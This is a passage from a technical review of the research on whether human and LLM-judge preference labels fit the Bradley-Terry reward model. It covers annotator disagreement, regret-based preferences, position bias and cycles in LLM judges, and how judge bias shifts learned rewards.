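Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to use age, education, politics, personality and other traits to predict which annotators would be inconsistent, but these traits had almost no predictive value. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that traits such as education and experience of toxic behaviour help explain systematic disagreement about which prompts are harmful. A person's background seems to affect what they judge harmful more than how much their ratings vary, so developers probably can't fix inconsistency by screening out certain kinds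 of annotator.

### Disagreement between people

Annotators often disagree with each other, as developers' published agreement rates suggest. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been available only with those labels merged. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. The researchers call a pair divergent if annotators favoured different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

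| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read a sample of divergent pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and vague prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

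Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes. This is plausible for the necklaces, but they inferred it from the texts without questioning the annotators. Only asking the same people again would show whether they have lasting tastes or merely wavered, and the same is true of the 50/50 splits that Saravanan and colleagues analysed.

When annotators are divided over a pair, a fitted reward should give both responses similar values. Zhang and colleagues found that it often does not. A publicly released reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 84% when MultiPref annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. The Bradley-Terry models the researchers trained themselves were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Most pipelines train on the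 majority vote, which hides the division, but training on every individual label did not solve the problem. It made the MultiPref model less confident in general, lowering the average probability on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, without clearly separating the divided pairs from the rest.

This is a failure of the learned reward and is not direct evidence against the latent reward. A Bradley-Terry model can represent an evenly divided pair with a reward gap of zero. But these networks had to predict from the text alone which pairs would divide people, and they did not do this well.

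### Ratings that conflict with choices

If one latent reward produces both a person's ratings and their choices, then the response with the higher rating should usually win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from the same year. The study collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses. The scores and choices conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons by humans, and in 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

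The conflicts are less serious than those figures suggest. Annotators could call a pair equal, so a conflict includes any case in which one method recorded a tie and the other a winner. The human annotators often gave the maximum score of 7. If two responses both got 7 and an annotator then preferred the first, the study would count a conflict, although the annotator may have had no higher score to give. Bansal and colleagues also collected the ratings and choices independently, so some conflicts may be disagreements between different people. They found that conflicts were more common when the responses seemed close in quality, as a random utility model would predict.

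They also observed that people tended to give higher ratings to responses with denser information, but put more weight on accuracy when comparing two responses side by side. This is harder to explain as noise. If it is right, ratings and choices come from two different standards, and a reward fitted to one will misrepresent the other. This would be an example of Infante and colleagues' point about valuing options separately and choosing between them.

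Whether people compare responses or rate them individually can affect which method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its ratings, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the results side by side, the choice-trained model improved on the original language model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated responses individually, the choice-trained model improved on it by 4 points and the rating-trained model by 5. The language models in this study are now obsolete, but how people respond to rating forms has probably changed less.

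### Summed reward and regret

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly can show whether their answers are unstable, but not how a stable reward determines a label. In game-like tasks, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were, as measured by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the same starting point.

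Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination. Each step subtracts 1 from its total reward, and arriving adds 50, so the best possible total is 45. An annotator compares two short paths. In one, the van takes two steps towards the destination. In the other, it takes two steps away but collects a coin worth 1 on each step, and there are no coins on the way back.

| | Two steps towards | Two steps away, with coins |
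|---|---|---|
| Reward during the path | −2 | 0 |
| Steps still to go | 3 | 7 |
| Best total from there | 47 | 43 |
| Best total including the path | 45 | 43 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with summed reward prefers the coin path 88% of the time. If the formula uses regret instead, an annotator with the same latent reward prefers the direct path 88% of the time.

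Using the wrong model can therefore reverse what the developer learns. If labels follow regret, two coin steps lose to two plain steps 88% of the time. A developer who fits summed reward to these labels gets a total of −4 for the coin path, 2 below the direct path's, and so a value of −1 for each coin instead of +1.

To see which model describes people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards shown as amounts of money. They showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of short paths and asked which path in each pair they preferred. They removed people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

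The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer paths that left the van better placed. This is more specific evidence that they consider more than the reward collected along the way.

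The difference mattered most when labels were scarce. With fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, but the summed-reward model needed a second batch of pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without that batch, its policies were worse than moving at random.

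### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the path ends. An annotator who doubts this may prefer a more cautious path. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it drives clumsily, so two annotators who weigh time against safety in the same way may choose different roads because they disagree about how well the car will drive.

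To test whether beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues used videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned participants to watch a car drive well, watch a car drift across lanes and crash, or watch no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving.

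Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crashes favoured the safer clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

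The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect may not apply to less certain judgments. The videos may also have changed more than participants' beliefs. Participants described the car as less safe after watching it crash, but the crash may also have reminded them how much they care about safety. That would change the latent reward itself, and would produce the same labels as a change in beliefs.

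Dandekar and colleagues also argue that annotators should consider what the agent can do. In their simulation, an agent crosses a small grid with cliffs and moves at random some of the time. When it moved at random half the time, labels that took this into account led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed a perfect agent. When it never moved at random, labels that assumed a perfect agent led to a return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed it moved at random half the time. Labels that assumed a perfect agent also gave the best results when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, so matching the labels to the agent's ability did not always help.

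### Training annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to improve the fit between preference models and labels by changing the labels, whereas developers usually change the model. Using the delivery game, they encouraged some participants to judge by summed reward and others by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

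| Intervention | People per group | Labels closer to summed reward? | Labels closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each path's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

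Showing annotators the numbers works only if the developer already knows the reward, so it mainly shows that people can follow either model. Teaching people a model is more practical, but the regret training did not carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning new rules tired people out. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, because the control group's labels already fitted regret better than the trained group's labels fitted summed reward. This agrees with the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues.

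The last intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to make people consider how well a path turned out moved their labels significantly towards the regret model instead of the intended one.

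These groups are very small. Ten people can supply about 500 labels, and the significance tests for the taught groups compare individual labels. But labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are.

Labels that fitted the model better usually led to better policies, but not always. People who had learned to judge by summed reward gave labels that fitted the model well, yet the rewards learned from those labels led to worse policies than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward's arbitrary constant. When two paths have the same number of steps, adding 2 to the reward of every step doesn't change any label. But it changes a reward of -1 per step to +1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever without reaching the destination. Adding a constant does no harm when the reward is for a single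 response to a prompt.

### From grid worlds to text

Most preference data for language models concerns single responses, for which the summed-reward and regret models predict the same labels, so experiments on single responses cannot distinguish the two models. The regret of a response is the reward of the best possible response minus its own reward. When an annotator compares two responses to one prompt, the best possible reward is the same for both, so the responses differ in regret by exactly as much as they differ in reward.

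The distinction could matter again in longer conversations, where a clarifying question gives the user little immediately but may lead to a much better answer later. Annotators who judge only what the reply delivers will mark it down, while those who judge whether asking was a good decision may not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for such tasks, but they tested only games.

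In the grid experiments, participants learned what every coin and road surface was worth before labelling anything, so the researchers knew the reward and could study how people used it. Text annotators aren't told how much tact, accuracy and brevity are worth, and they may disagree about this or have no settled view. The grid experiments therefore can't test whether people have a latent reward for essays or medical advice.

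It is also harder to influence how people label text without changing what they value. In the delivery game, a coin is worth 1 whichever question the researchers ask, so a change in the labels must come from how people use the reward. If a developer replaces "Which response do you prefer?" with "Which response is more helpful?", annotators may apply a different standard. The labels could then fit a Bradley-Terry reward more closely but represent the annotators' own preferences less well.

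Beliefs about the agent are more likely to matter for text, because annotators often know their labels will train a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgment to teach it a norm they thought it should follow. Such a label records what the annotator wants the model to learn, which may not be the response they would prefer to receive.

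## Audits of LLM judges and reward models as labellers

Unlike a person, an LLM judge doesn't get tired, and it has no memory of its earlier answers if each query starts afresh. A developer can show it the same pair of responses hundreds of times, in both orders, and have it compare every response with every other. This allows direct tests for preference cycles and for win rates that are inconsistent with each other.

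### Which labellers can produce a cycle

A reward model's labels can't form a cycle, because its scores are an exact r*, though not necessarily the one that people hold. An LLM judge that scores one response at a time, for example from 1 to 9, can't produce a cycle either if the developer stores a single score for each response, though many pairs will tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of benchmark pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's in 35%. The judge also assigns probabilities to the other scores, and averaging all the scores, weighted by probability, breaks most ties. In the tied pairs, the response with the higher average was the one the benchmark marks as better 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

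Cycles can return if the developer draws a fresh score for every comparison. Suppose the judge gives response A a score of 2, 4 or 9, response B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and response C a score of 3, 5 or 7, with each score equally likely. All three average 5, but A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. One rule that Wang and colleagues tested prefers the response more likely to outscore the other, so it would produce this cycle even without sampling. With GPT-4o as the judge, this rule was 87.8% accurate, compared with 88.0% for average scores. Developers therefore lose little accuracy by using averages, which guarantee an r*.

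An LLM judge that compares two responses side by side may have no latent reward function r*, because its evaluation of one response can depend on the other.

### Comparing responses and scoring them separately

Style also affects LLM judges more when they compare responses side by side than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open-weight models judged pairs of chatbot responses. Another language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The rewritten response won in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judges scored each response separately.

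In a second test, both responses followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, and the judges had to assess only that. They gave the two responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in 2% to 7% of side-by-side comparisons. Comparing two texts directly seems to make a judge look for a difference, and rely on style when the texts don't differ in the quality it has to assess.

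Stable scores can still be inaccurate. A judge that gives most competent responses a 6 will ignore small improvements as well as flattery. Some of the rewrites in the first test may also have been improvements, since those responses had no objective standard of quality. When Wang and colleagues compared judges with benchmark labels, GPT-4o was more accurate side by side (90.5%) than with separate scores (88.0%), while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scores (79.3% against 74.2%). Separate scoring guarantees an r*, but with a strong judge it may therefore agree slightly less often with people.

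### How often judges contradict themselves

If a judge decided every comparison by flipping a coin, 25% of triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. This rate is a useful benchmark for three studies of side-by-side judging.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions with responses from many chatbots. For each instruction, a judge compared three chatbots' responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

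Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested somewhat newer judges on long answers to real questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They left out triples in which one answer won the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then create a cycle. Leaving these out raises the cycle rate of a judge that picks at random from 25% to about 33%. They didn't report how many triples they tested, so it is hard to know how precise their rates are.

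In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles, with separate comparisons for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ranges below cover all four criteria.

| Study | Judge | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
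| | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8–3.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.3–2.6% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2–2.5% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 2.9–4.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were little more transitive than random choices. The other judges were mostly transitive, especially the summary judges. Rates of intransitivity depended on the material as well as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was lowest when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability and highest when they were close.

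Even when the rate of cyclic triples is low, many articles can have at least one. Eight summaries form 56 triples, and between 33% and 67% of articles had a cyclic triple, depending on the judge and criterion. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the average hides inconsistency concentrated in a few articles, which is true for some judges. Mistral-Small-3.1 had cycles in 4.1% of its coherence triples, which would affect about 90% of articles if they were spread evenly and independently, but only 50% had any. In one article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, close to the maximum of 20 for eight items. Llama-3.1-70B's cycles do not appear concentrated, since its rate of 0.8% would affect about 36% of articles if spread evenly, and 33% were affected.

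Mistral-Small-3.1 also shows that transitivity is poor evidence of agreement with people. About 96% of its coherence triples were consistent, but the ranking of the eight summarisation systems derived from its verdicts correlated at only 0.07 with the human ranking, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations are rough because there were only eight systems. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles left Mistral's correlation unchanged and slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's.

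### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. It can create cycles in a judge's preferences even when the responses are equally good. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the developer lists each pair in that order.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders did not remove its cycles, because many of the averages were near 50% and tiny fluctuations decided the winner. For GPT-4-Turbo, which had clearer preferences, averaging reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random.

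Xu and colleagues also found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same when the response order was swapped, so position bias doesn't explain every cycle. They suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when responses are close in quality. Asking it to reason before answering reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both. A checklist of what to look for helped slightly.

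Verdicts that change with the order of the responses still contain information about quality. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. Its accuracy was 57% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. If the judge gives A 90% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the separate verdicts cancel out, but the average of 65% still favours A. However, averaging doesn't restore the spacing that Bradley-Terry requires, as the earlier example of averaged labels showed.

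Averaging over instructions removes cycles more effectively. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on each pair of 20 chatbots and found no cycles. When they chose the order of the two responses at random instead of averaging over both orders, cycles between chatbots appeared but were rare. The average win rates still did not fit Bradley-Terry exactly. One chatbot drew 50–50 with a second, which beat a third 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first should also have beaten the third 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

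This is more reassuring for someone compiling a leaderboard than for someone training a reward model. A leaderboard needs one score per chatbot, and inconsistencies on single instructions mostly cancel out in that score. A reward model learns from labels on individual responses, where the cycles occur.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A cycle is an extreme violation of the hidden-reward assumption. Win rates can also rule out a large class of reward models without forming one. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

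P(A beats C) ≥ max(P(A beats B), P(B beats C))

Any random utility model with the same independent noise for every response has this property. A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. With the same noise everywhere, a larger lead can't mean a lower win rate. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter, which makes the condition weaker than Bradley-Terry. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the possibilities include:

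| A beats C | Consistent ranking? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Bradley-Terry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | No | No | No |

A labeller who follows Bradley-Terry half the time and answers at random the other half could produce the second row. No choice of rewards could produce the third or fourth row if the noise is the same for every response.

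Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question, and sampled several answers each time. They identified the options by random letters, so a bias towards the letter A could not favour any one item.

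The test works as follows:

1. Rank the 50 items by average win rate, and take every triple in that order.
2. Measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of the larger of the other two rates, counting zero if it doesn't. Average this shortfall over all triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference in the two items' average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
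4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as the real one, and count how many have an average shortfall at least as large.

Step 4 is necessary because even a perfect random utility model will show some violations when the number of answers is limited.

The test rejected a single noisy ordering for nearly every combination of model and task. To check whether mixing prompts had caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order. All the results they list were significant at the 5% level, and most reached the lowest p-value that 1,000 simulations can give. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

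The size of the violations varied widely. With wording and order held fixed, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the Moral Machine was typically 9 percentage points larger than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points. This is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, and it may come from the test, which uses differences in average win rates in place of reward gaps. That approximation is accurate only when the rewards are close together.

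A model with a single ordering could also fail the test if its rewards are noisier for some items than for others. Suppose a model's estimates of the populations of cities A and B are fairly precise, but its estimate for C is vague. Their rewards are 2, 0 and −0.5, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 for A and B and 5 for C. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the model has one ranking and one reward for each city. Unequal noise of this kind can't produce a true cycle, so the athlete, the executive and the old woman are better evidence against a single ordering, though they are only one triple out of 19,600.

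### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws on a different one from answer to answer. A mixture of orderings can produce a cycle in the same way as a group of voters. In their model, each answer has three steps:

1. Pick ordering k with probability π_k.
2. With probability α_k, choose between the two items at random.
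3. Otherwise, follow Bradley-Terry with the rewards of ordering k.

The predicted win rate is therefore

P(A beats B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))]

where r_k is the reward function for ordering k. The fit allows up to five orderings and favours using few. To summarise the result, the researchers calculate an effective number of orderings, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two equally common orderings count as 2, but if one accounts for 90% of answers and the other for 10%, they count as 1.38.

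| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

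The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, so those numbers are unreliable. The values near 5 should also be read with caution, because they are close to the maximum the fit allows, and in simulations the method was worse at recovering five orderings than fewer.

Eight of the 28 fits to language models needed only one ordering, but a single noisy ordering did not always pass the earlier test in these cases. Gemma 4 31B needed one ordering on the Moral Machine, yet its average shortfall was about 3 points larger than in the simulations. OLMo 3 7B needed one for half-lives, and its shortfall was almost 8 points larger. Unless the fit missed some orderings, something other than a mixture must explain these violations. Unequal noise is one candidate, and Chawla and colleagues mention another, that the noise on different comparisons may be related.

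The human figure comes from the original Moral Machine participants. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protects people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. The three orderings may well belong to different people who each hold only one. A language model is one network, so its orderings would have to alternate within a single labeller.

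On the factual tasks, multiple orderings can't represent different values, because each pair has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ordering. It placed Denver third in two other orderings, which together had 41% of the weight. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. The same mathematics fits both the confusion about Denver and the disagreement about whom to protect, so finding several orderings doesn't show that a model has several sets of values.

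It doesn't show that the model switches between them at random either. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all wordings and both orders, so an ordering could partly reflect how the model responds to one wording. The fit also uses only the win rate for each pair, so it can't show whether answers assigned to one ordering belong together. As with anonymous human annotators, different mixtures can produce similar pairwise win rates, and the choice between them then depends on the assumed Bradley-Terry form.

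Predicting withheld answers is a fairer test of what the mixture adds. Chawla and colleagues withheld all answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been withheld. The mixture predicted win rates at least as well as single-ordering models in most cases. Its advantage was greatest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. It was small or absent for jokes and populations, even though some of those fits used three or more orderings, so the extra orderings did not always improve predictions for new pairs.

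Gemma 4 31B has a single moral ordering, which resembles the most common human one (correlation 0.68). Its labels would give no weight to the different ordering behind 26% of human answers, although it might look like the best of the seven judges to a developer who needs consistent moral labels.

### How a judge's bias reaches the learned reward

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive what happens to a reward fitted to the labels of a judge that differs systematically from people. They assume that people follow Bradley-Terry and that their reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair, let δ be the judge's probability of preferring A minus the human probability, and let X be A's features minus B's. If the developer has unlimited labels from the judge, what matters is the average of their product over the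 compared pairs:

b = average of δ × X

If b is zero, the fit returns the human weights. Otherwise, the fitted weights differ from the human ones by H⁻¹b, where H measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a change in the weights. This shift does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more labels reduces only the random error.

Suppose people's reward rises by 1 per unit of accuracy and doesn't depend on length, while the judge's reward rises by the same amount for accuracy and by 0.5 for every extra 100 words. Response A is one unit less accurate than B and 300 words longer. People prefer A 27% of the time, but the judge prefers it 62% of the time because its reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B. The judge's labels contain no cycles and fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the learned reward recovers the judge's r* and ranks A above B. Du and colleagues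 show that if the bias could involve any of the reward's own features, judge labels alone reveal only the sum of the human weights and the bias. Separating the two requires human labels.

Real judges' errors seem to favour longer answers. In the data of Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 419 pairs of long answers. It chose the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one in 248 of them, and did the reverse in 171. Gemini-2.5-flash favoured longer answers almost as much, and Llama-4-Scout less. Part of this pattern could arise if people preferred the shorter answer in most pairs, since the judges would then have more chances to err towards the longer one.

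A developer might try to solve the problem by calibrating the judge, so that people prefer A in 80% of the pairs to which the judge gives A a probability of 80%. That need not be enough. Suppose the reward has one feature, with a human weight of 1. In half the pairs, the responses differ by one unit and people choose the better one 73% of the time. In the other half they differ by two units, and people choose the better one 88% of the time. The judge can always tell which response is better but not by how much, so it gives the better one 80.6% every time. This is the average of the two human rates, so the judge is calibrated. The fitted weight still depends on which pairs the developer has it label:

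| Pairs that the judge labels | Fitted weight (human weight = 1) |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of both kinds | 0.89 |
| Only pairs that differ by one unit | 1.42 |
| Only pairs that differ by two units | 0.71 |

In the first row, the judge's errors on the two kinds of pair are equal and opposite, but they don't cancel in b because a larger difference in features gives one of them twice the influence. The other rows show why choosing the most informative pairs can make the problem worse: it changes the mix of comparisons, so errors that balanced in the calibration data may no longer balance. The shift changes only the spacing of the rewards when there is a single feature, but it can also change their order when there are several.

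Du and colleagues propose estimating the judge's bias and the human reward together from a few human labels and a larger number of judge labels. Their method selects pairs on which bias and reward have distinguishable effects, and gives priority to errors that would change the trained policy. They tested it with 17 LLM judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses. Each run used 32 to 512 current human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, plus several thousand older comparisons from which the researchers had learned the form of each judge's bias.

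The resulting policies lost 29% less, on average, than those from an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap between bias and reward when choosing pairs. This loss is measured against a reward fitted to other human labels, so people might not notice the difference. The two methods predicted new human choices about equally well, with 58.27% and 58.21% accuracy, and choosing pairs at random gave 58.22%. Using only the human labels gave 56.84%, so judge labels helped when the fit allowed for their bias. Every method that used judge labels corrected for this bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm it would have done uncorrected.

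## Comparisons with models that loosen the assumption

Violations of the Bradley-Terry model matter to a developer only if another model would predict new labels better or lead to a better policy. Some alternatives change only the training objective, while others use several reward functions or none. Many tests of these alternatives use labels or scores from a reward model or an LLM judge, so an improvement may not hold when people judge the results.

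### Keeping the order without the win rates

Choosing the best response from a batch takes only the order of the rewards, so Sun and colleagues ask whether a developer needs to model win rates at all. Their alternative splits each labelled pair into two training examples. An ordinary classifier takes one response with its prompt and predicts whether that response won its comparison, with no information about the opponent. The log-odds of winning then serve as the reward:

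r(y) = log(P(y won) / P(y lost))

With unlimited data, the classifier's score equals log(p+/p−). Bradley-Terry gives the same result when winners and losers are independent. In other cases the two can differ, because the classifier ignores the strength of the opponent. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A appears only against B, while B appears against C nine times as often as against A. A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 82%, so the classifier ranks B first, while a Bradley-Terry fit correctly ranks A first.

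Sun and colleagues tested the classifier and Bradley-Terry using gold reward models as annotators. They used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses and scored the picks with the gold model. Across six language models and two datasets, the classifier generally produced larger improvements. Its performance also fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

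The simulated labels in the noise tests followed Bradley-Terry exactly, so the classifier's advantage can't be due to Bradley-Terry misdescribing the noise. More likely, the classifier is easier to fit when labels are scarce and noisy. The test design also suited the classifier, because both responses in a pair came from the same language model and so faced opponents of similar strength.

Neither method requires both responses to answer the same prompt, and pairing responses to different prompts improved the learned rewards. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were close in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so the simulated annotator makes fewer mistakes. But this assumes that rewards are comparable across prompts, which is stronger than the usual assumption, and a person might be unable to say whether a poem is better than a proof.

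### A range of scores for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single number with a probability for each score from 1 to 9. The chance of preferring A is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(s) p_B(t), over all scores s > t

Here p_A(s) is the probability that A's score is s. The model uses the probabilities a language model already assigns to the digits 1 to 9, so it adds no parameters. Bradley-Terry corresponds to a continuous version in which every response's score distribution has the same shape and only its position varies.

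During training, this model can represent cycles like the one from sampled scores in the earlier LLM judge example. In use, however, it gives each response its average score, which restores a single reward function.

Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper's headline gain of 2.9 to 7.4 points is over other reward models, which had different base models and training data. One of them, a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek, scored 68.3 on a benchmark of human preferences, against 63.9 for the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model. The DeepSeek model also did slightly better on a benchmark of correct answers, but much worse on the other two.

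A separate test on role-playing conversations included a Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin:

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with margin | Ordinal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Role play and general data | 66.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

The margin accounts for nearly all of the ordinal model's advantage. Another variant reached 65.4 and 70.2, but it was also trained on labels marking responses as good, normal or bad. These labels supply an absolute standard that comparisons lack, so this gain comes from more information rather than a weaker assumption.

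### Allowing for unreliable labellers

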